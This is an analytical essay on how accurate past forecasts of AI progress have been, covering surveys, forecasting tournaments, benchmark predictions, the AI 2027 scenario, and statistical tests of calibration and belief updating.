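Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years have now passed. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and talk to patients and other doctors.

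In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Hinton's prediction, Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. It had settled five predictions by September 2026, and the only one that came true was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

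One success in five is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general, because the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Some verdicts are also debatable, since people can disagree about what it means for an agent to "join the workforce".

In his October 2026 review of the previous 18 months, Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were almost the only group to expect too much, and only by a little. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done quite well. The effect on longer forecasts depends on the kind of error. If events tend to come up to a year later than leaders expect, one they expect in five years should arrive within six, but if events tend to take up to three times as long as they expect, it could take fifteen. Eighteen months of forecasts aren't enough to show which pattern holds.

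### Ninety-five dates for AGI

Famous failures are a biased sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic by gathering 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made over about six decades by experts and non-experts. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

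Forecasters can say for sixty years that AGI is twenty years away without contradicting themselves, if they think the chance of it arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't already, stays constant. A median wait of twenty years implies a yearly chance of about 3.4%, which leaves about a 14% chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without AGI. The long run of failures should therefore have made people doubt the twenty-year figure, but it didn't rule it out.

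Many of the predicted dates were also still years away in 2012. In 2009, for instance, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI between 2018 and 2036. Armstrong and Sotala showed that experts disagreed too much for most of them to be right, but couldn't show which ones were wrong. Their study also provides little evidence about five-year forecasts, since most people in it expected human-level AI to take much longer.

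### A sceptic's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, has kept one of the longest public forecasting records. On 1 January 2018 he published many dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year's Day since, most recently in January 2026. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, that others would happen no earlier than a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime.

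Brooks was right that self-driving cars would spread slowly. Several companies were promising them within a year or two when he wrote his list, and some of those companies have since given up. He also made a remarkably good prediction about a breakthrough. He expected people to agree on the next big thing in AI after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and thought that somebody had probably already published papers about it. In his view this came true in 2023 with ChatGPT and similar systems, which are based on the transformer paper of 2017. He had not known which idea it would be, and he had at one point expected a different one. (Others would call language models a form of deep learning, and so not the next thing after it.)

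Brooks was too sceptical about driverless taxis. He thought a service that could pick up and drop off passengers anywhere, even within a limited part of a major US city, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks stresses that people still help the cars remotely when they get stuck, which is a fair point about how autonomous they are, but passengers could use the service more than seven years before his earliest date.

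A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2032" can be wrong only if it happens early, and a prediction that it will happen "by the end of 2025" can be wrong only if it happens late. Sceptics tend to make the first kind and enthusiasts the second, so the direction of their errors partly reflects how they phrase their predictions. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking for probabilities.

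### The Metaculus tournaments

One of the first tournaments about AI ran from December 2018 to December 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI's progress, wrote 100 questions based on interviews about what policymakers needed to know, and received 2,700 predictions. The average Brier score on the questions that had resolved by then was 0.146, about the same as someone would get by always giving 62% to the outcome that occurred. This suggests the crowd's forecasts were only modestly informative.

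Early forecasters on Metaculus may also have expected slightly too much to happen. On 41 questions about whether some AI development would occur by a deadline, usually less than a year away, their probabilities implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. They were also overconfident on questions that asked for a quantity. On 16 such questions, the answer should have fallen within the middle half of their distribution about eight times, but it did only twice.

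In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned another set of forecasts from Metaculus, which collected them in a tournament with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the crowd's forecasts on the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he checked where the true value fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th.

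Across all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no sign of bias. But when Prieto separated the questions by type, he found that forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily be chance.

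The benchmark questions are more relevant to AGI than the questions about computing power or the number of papers, because benchmarks measure AI directly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had none of the chips used to train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference dates than on how fast the field is growing.

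About 70% of the Metaculus crowd's AI forecasts were more accurate than treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. That is a low standard, and the crowd beat it by less than it did on Metaculus's other questions of this type. When its forecasts were too high, they were often much too high, with more of the true values below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Forecasts were no less accurate for questions two years ahead than for those less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts, although two years is far short of five.

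### From benchmarks to Olympiad gold

Language models then began to improve faster than almost anyone expected. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best AI then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the score reached 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both did badly in this project, with actual scores in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

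In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes in AI.

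| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but not well on any of them. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four results are also not fully independent tests, because much the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

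Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the superforecasters did worse on AI but made up for it on other topics. The low forecasts for AI benchmarks don't reflect a general tendency to expect slow progress, since both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

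Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the average participant couldn't beat either of two very simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the average participant, but only slightly better than assuming no change and no better than extending the trend.

These comparisons cover all the subjects in the tournament, so they don't prove that trends are the best guide to AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that assumes no change would have done terribly on MATH.

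The organisers also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had been especially worried or relaxed about human extinction, that would have been some evidence about the risk itself. The organisers found that accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on any of the long-term dangers.

### A survey that got the benchmarks right

Forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately in a survey about 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

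| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
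| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The 40% forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than the starting score of 2% suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score to 24%. People who answered after that had to foresee an increase of 16 points instead of 38. The announcement also raised the starting score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, but the forecasts for that test were too high. Some forecasters had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum once they get that far, which didn't happen on this test.

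Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Based on forecasters' stated reasons, Epoch AI suspects that many considered how hard the test was but not how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publicising how good their models were at hacking.

The error on revenue was larger, partly because the survey gave a starting figure from August 2024, and the true rate had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many people assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still much too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Some of the people most excited about AI had badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected public concern to grow roughly seven to nine times as much as it did, perhaps because they assumed that everyone else would soon be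 as interested in AI as they were.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting AI progress as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People who expected HLMI soon gave higher forecasts on benchmarks, but someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks measure little of what AGI requires.

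### How fast is the world moving through AI 2027?

The *AI 2027* scenario contains enough dated numbers for its authors to check it against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each quantity moved with its pace in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, six months after the scenario was published. In the scenario, companies reached that value in June, after two months, so the real pace was about a third of the predicted one. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the scenario.

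*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. According to a footnote, seven of the 15 quantities were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result.

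In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the method. They had added new data, some of which showed faster progress, but they had also dropped the oldest predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were among the least accurate. Comparing the February and August estimates therefore doesn't show how much progress sped up between those months.

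The scenario had AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. That would happen in late 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace and in early 2027 at 90%. Either would be impressive, because one of its authors had described the scenario as faster than four in five possible outcomes, so events would be expected to lag behind it. The grades mostly cover money, computing power and coding, so they don't show whether the second half of the story, in which AI goes from automating code to surpassing people at everything within about a year, is equally accurate.

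The authors graded their own predictions, though they published all the predictions and results and acknowledged several mistakes. Their largest error was about how important AI would seem to the American public. They also predicted that China would have merged its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, and that the leading US company would have secured itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff. Neither seems to have happened.

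Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Four years later, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, and nobody has counted how many similar stories from 2021 turned out badly. Still, the earlier story's apparent accuracy is some evidence that Kokotajlo's success with *AI 2027* was more than luck.

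### The first results from LEAP

LEAP, the panel that puts AGI around 2050, has asked a much broader group about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament run for US intelligence agencies, and the forecasting company Good Judgment certified the others for their accuracy.

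Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with events in October 2026. Most of the panel expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the rate was already $100 billion by July. Panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

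Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030, so even many optimists expected such scores to take several more years.

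The timing of the review exaggerates the pattern somewhat. By October 2026, results could already have exceeded a December forecast that was too low, but a forecast that looked too high still had two months to come true. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The results for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and FrontierMath scores exceeded their 2026 forecast by so much that no later result could make it accurate.

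### A mathematical surprise

The largest recorded forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. djbinder dates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 20 November.

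Forecasters with more recent information did only slightly better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025, weeks after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, who had done better than most of the panel on other questions, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

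He had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. This was reasonable in 2025, and many people who doubt that AGI is near rely on the same distinction, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

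In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when an AI solved one of these problems, meaning that it was very far off. He complains that sceptics now treat each achievement as something nobody had ever doubted and pick a new one to wait for. The 2054 figure is useful because written forecasts prevent that kind of revision. Without it, many researchers would probably remember having expected something much sooner.

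However, one survey question can't show that AI researchers are always too cautious. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports a smaller survey from 2016, which asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right overall, because the errors went in both directions. The researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it did so about three years early. They also expected it to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* within three years and to fold laundry within six, but it missed both deadlines. When researchers answered similar questions in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, they predicted that AI would need several years to do some language tasks that it could do within months.

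### What people get wrong depends on the question

The records above fit together better once they are sorted by what people were trying to forecast.

| Kind of question | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low, though often close for one year ahead | MATH: forecast 13%, result 50% |
| Mathematical research | Much too low | Forecast 2054, result 2026 |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low | Forecast $16 billion, result $30.4 billion |
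| Supercomputers and numbers of papers | Too high | Metaculus tournament |
| Public concern | Too high | Forecast 2%, result about 0.6% |
| National output and employment | About right so far | Most expected little effect, and there has been little |
| Replacing people in whole occupations | Too high | Radiologists |
| AGI | Every date that has passed was too early | Simon, Minsky, Musk |

Customers are spending far more on AI than forecasters expected, but the economy has hardly changed, mostly because AI revenue is still small compared with national output. Annualized revenue of $100 billion is enormous for two young companies but only about 0.3% of US output. Revenue can therefore keep beating forecasts for some time before AI clearly affects the figures for growth or jobs. Economic forecasts have been easy to get right so far, because it was enough to predict that little would change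 yet.

The row for AGI contains only failed forecasts, which is almost unavoidable until AGI arrives. Any forecast date that has already passed was too early, while a date that is too late can't be proven wrong before then. Overconfident dates have been common, but we can't tell from this record whether today's dates are too early.

A few scored forecasts about AGI have not yet been resolved. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does affirm it, the result will count heavily against both groups, and far more against the superforecasters. If he does not, both will get excellent scores, 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the gap will be too small to show which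 group forecast better.

### Who did best?

Experts have usually predicted AI's abilities more accurately than superforecasters. Todd found this in his review, where superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts also did better in the 2022 tournament and the second year of Steinhardt's project. People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress, such as those in AI Digest's survey and the AI Futures Project, have been more accurate still on benchmarks. But even they have sometimes underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's own model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the project inferred from METR's report in November 2026.

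These groups are hard to compare because they answered different questions at different times. AI Digest's participants forecast one year ahead, and some of them had just seen o3, while participants in the 2022 tournament forecast up to three years ahead and had not yet seen ChatGPT. If AI Digest had surveyed its readers in the summer of 2022, they might also have failed to predict the Olympiad result.

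Progress also sped up during the period Todd covers, so anyone who tended to give high numbers would have looked well informed. The same tendency would have looked foolish in the years when companies were promising driverless cars. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers have any special skill at forecasting, but think their familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make informed guesses.

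### Why following the trend worked

Long before these tournaments, a study of political forecasts found that experts did worse than crude extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* cites that study and argues that AI may be easier to forecast than it seems. Nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but the combined effect of many small and large advances has been strikingly regular in fields such as computer chips, solar power and gene sequencing. AI's measured performance at games and image recognition had also improved steadily by 2017. Forecasters can extrapolate such trends without knowing which idea will produce the next improvement.

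People often underestimate AI progress because they expect scores to rise by a fixed number of points when they are actually growing by a multiple. Suppose an AI's score on a hard test goes from 2% to 4% in four months. Someone who expects another two points every four months will forecast 8% a year after the first score. If the score is doubling every four months, it will be 16%, and four months later it will be 32% instead of 10%. Todd made this mistake in some of his early forecasts. Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, and scores usually rise more slowly near the top. Extending a trend can therefore also produce forecasts that are too high, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, where progress slowed earlier than people expected.

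Todd's other mistake was to hedge between two trends. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a quantity doubles every seven months on the old trend and every 3.6 months on the new one, then in 18 months it grows sixfold on the old trend and 32-fold on the new one. Averaging the number of doublings gives about 14-fold growth. Hedging was reasonable at the time, because progress could have slowed down again.

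Superforecasters' predictions may have been too low for a related reason. They earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, such as whether a government will fall within a year, where assuming that things will stay as they are is usually right. That assumption also helps on questions about nuclear war, but it produces forecasts that are too low for a benchmark whose score doubles every few months. If this explanation is right, superforecasters should improve as they get used to AI, but one year of surprises wasn't enough in Steinhardt's project.

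Forecasters could follow FrontierMath scores from month to month and extend the trend. The number of Millennium Prize problems that AI had solved stayed at zero until September 2026, so extending that trend would have predicted no solutions. To foresee the first one, people had to guess what FrontierMath score an AI would need before it could do original mathematics, and even those who read the scores correctly guessed wrong.

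## Does a good forecasting record make AGI odds reliable?

A good record on short-term questions supports a forecaster's AGI odds only if the same skill applies to forecasting AGI, which nobody can check directly yet. Measuring calibration takes many events, and AGI will arrive at most once. Some predicted dates have already passed, but Sarma and colleagues point out that most came from informal remarks about vague targets, so nobody can grade them as probabilities.

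### How much one outcome will settle

Suppose Anna gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and Ben gives it 10%. If it arrives, Anna gave that outcome five times the probability Ben did, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should be 83% confident that Anna was the better guide. If it doesn't arrive, Ben gave that outcome 90% and Anna gave it 50%, a ratio of only 1.8 to one, so the same person should be only 64% confident that Ben was the better guide.

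Evidence for Ben's forecast would build slowly. If both repeated their own odds for each new five-year period, it would take five periods without AGI, or 25 years, to favour him by about 19 to one (1.8⁵).

Questions that can be settled sooner can help, but only if Anna and Ben expect different answers. They might agree that AI will handle month-long coding projects by 2028 but disagree about how much of AGI that amounts to. Success in 2028 would then favour neither. This may partly explain why accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's long-range views.

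### When fifty questions count as two

Fifty resolved questions about benchmarks may provide less evidence than fifty independent ones, because their results can be correlated. Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of passing each of fifty tests within a year, and it passed forty. Her forecasts implied about ten passes on average, and forty would have been practically impossible if the results were independent.

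But she may have been thinking about a single new training method. Suppose she gave it a 20% chance of working, and thought AI would have an 80% chance of passing each test if it worked and a 5% chance if it didn't. Her overall forecast for each test would still be 20%. If the method worked, she would have expected forty passes, so she was only a little unlucky. The fifty results mostly test her one judgement about whether the method would work.

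The correlation ρ between a forecaster's errors on any two questions is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. A set of n questions provides about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones on whether the person's forecasts are too high or too low on average.

| Correlation between errors | What 50 questions are worth | What 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
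| 0.05 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding questions soon stops helping. The correlation ρ is probably high for AI benchmarks, because an advance such as reasoning training raises scores in mathematics, coding and science together.

Good records are also weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason. The people who did best in Todd's review of the past 18 months may have been right mainly about one thing, that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Their forecasts on questions from other years and subjects would be better evidence of their skill than their forecasts on another dozen benchmarks from the same period.

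### From short questions to AGI

Sarma and colleagues call this the problem of limited transferability. A forecaster who is well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a named test by a named date may still be poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level intelligence. Extending a trend is often enough to predict a test score, but a forecaster predicting AGI also has to decide which trend matters and how far it must go. Short-term questions rarely test that decision.

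AI's abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left in the other 20%. A forecaster could therefore predict exactly when AI will reach 80% and still not know how long the rest will take.

A bad forecasting record is probably stronger evidence that someone's AGI odds are unreliable than a good record is that they are reliable. Someone who repeatedly gives 95% odds to events that happen 60% of the time is overconfident, and that overconfidence is likely to affect their AGI forecast too. A forecaster without this habit avoids one source of error but could still be wrong about AGI for other reasons.

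It is also unclear whose record should count. AI researchers know the technology but seldom practise forecasting, while superforecasters practise forecasting but know less about the technology. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues saw no empirical basis for giving either group more weight. Todd's review has since provided some evidence for favouring AI experts, who did better than the superforecasters. But it covers a single period of unusually fast progress, so it amounts to only a few independent tests.

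Lifland works on AI forecasting full-time, and Astral Codex Ten describes him as a superforecaster ranked first on RAND's forecasting initiative. But he wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". In August 2026 his median date for an automated coder was more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, although they had built the same model and studied the same data. Lifland's record is a reason to take his date seriously, but it can't show which of them is right.

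### Testing odds by how they change

Outsiders can't yet check AGI odds against the outcome, but they can check whether a forecaster revises them consistently. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and is sure that in a year she will say 60%. She already knows her reason for expecting the rise, so she should say 60% now. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests AI agents for this consistency, states the rule that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next update from what it already knows.

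Strictly, only the average change has to be zero. Anna can expect that a quiet year will probably lower her number slightly, as long as she also sees a small chance of news that would raise it a lot.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this idea into a test that compares two quantities. "Movement" is the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability, p. "Uncertainty" is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% (0.25) and zero when someone is certain. On average, a consistent person's movement equals the fall in their uncertainty.

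They illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps updating the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | How often | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails first | 50% | 25%, then 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Heads, then tails | 25% | 25%, 50%, then 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, then heads | 25% | 25%, 50%, then 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |

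The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 to zero. If someone's odds swing widely for years and they end up no more certain than before, they have probably been overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting trait. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the economists removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

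The test needs far more data than an AGI forecaster is likely to provide. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above 2.07 in a single series of forecasts is enough to reject consistency with 95% confidence. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31. A swing of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so passing even the lower cutoff would take 33 such swings. Noise also adds movement. If someone's reported forecasts typically differ from their actual beliefs by about five points, the noise adds an average of 0.005 per revision, or 0.1 over twenty revisions. *LLM sequential decision making* warns that such noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact.

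### Two forecasters' dates since 2018

Many AGI forecasters publish a median date instead of the probability for a fixed deadline, and dates are harder to test. A 50-percentage-point change in a probability is large for anyone, but a 20-year change in a date may be large or small depending on how uncertain the person was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average estimates, however erratic, could be typical of someone who updates consistently, given the right kind of uncertainty. Medians have the same problem, and they also tend to move a little later with each year that passes without AGI, even if nothing else has changed.

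The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians up to January 2026. The April 2026 dates below were calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
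| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians were around the start of 2028.

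The dates refer to several different events. The project worked out Kokotajlo's first two dates from the chances he had given for 2040 (30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020). His November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so some of the 20-year drop that year may come from forecasting a different event. Lifland's date from 2021 was for "transformative AI". The latest forecasts are for TED-AI and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which makes the dates earlier.

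Even allowing for this, Lifland's five revisions between 2021 and April 2025 were all in the same direction and totalled 29 years. If each had been equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all five matching would have been one in 16. This suggests he was reacting too slowly, though he may have had several real surprises. In 2021 he deliberately gave less weight to early dates, because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety.

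His next two revisions moved the dates later. They followed corrections to the team's model, intermediate results from its replacement, and a trial in which METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The direction of his past revisions was therefore a poor guide to the next ones throughout 2025, and again in 2026, when the dates stopped getting later.

Kokotajlo moved his date about three years later and then most of the way back. As a rough illustration, suppose his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 50% in January 2025, 20% a year later and 50% again in November 2026. The movement would be 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, while his uncertainty would not have fallen. That is more movement than a consistent person would have on average, but far below even the lower cutoff of 1.31.

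The Metaculus crowd's forecast changed even more. Sarma and colleagues report that its expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years to five by 2025. A consistent crowd could change its forecast that much only if it had been very surprised. The participants may also have changed, in which case the crowd's forecast could shift without any individual being inconsistent. People study this question because AI advanced faster than expected, so a fair test of whether crowds react too slowly would also include technologies whose expected arrival kept being delayed.

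Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier AGI dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, markets and computing models. How strong it is depends on how independent those methods are. The people behind all three saw the same AI models come out, so the agreement may reflect two or three releases that surprised them all.

### Too late or too far?

When so many people moved their forecasts to earlier dates in November 2026, critics accused them of both reacting too late and overreacting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months, so METR's report from inside Anthropic shouldn't have been such a shock. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far, and put the chance of a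 superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly and in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. METR's report was about automating AI research, so it should not change the mind of someone who thinks progress will stall between that point and AI that beats experts at everything. Evidence on the other side included a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its best AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's account, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which implies that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast. Informal polls at Anthropic had suggested twelve times as fast.

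*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. That can't settle this argument, because Mowshowitz and Tadepalli disagree about how strong the evidence was, but later forecast revisions might. If people overreacted in November, their predicted dates should move later during 2027 by more than the passing of time explains.

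### Who makes the forecasts?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*. Such predictions help a company raise money and hire people, so they are weaker evidence than the same predictions from someone with nothing to gain. Suppose a chief executive who believes AGI is near has a 90% chance of saying so, and one who doesn't has a 60% chance of saying so anyway. Hearing the prediction should then multiply a listener's odds that the executive believes it by only 1.5, raising a 20% probability to 27%.

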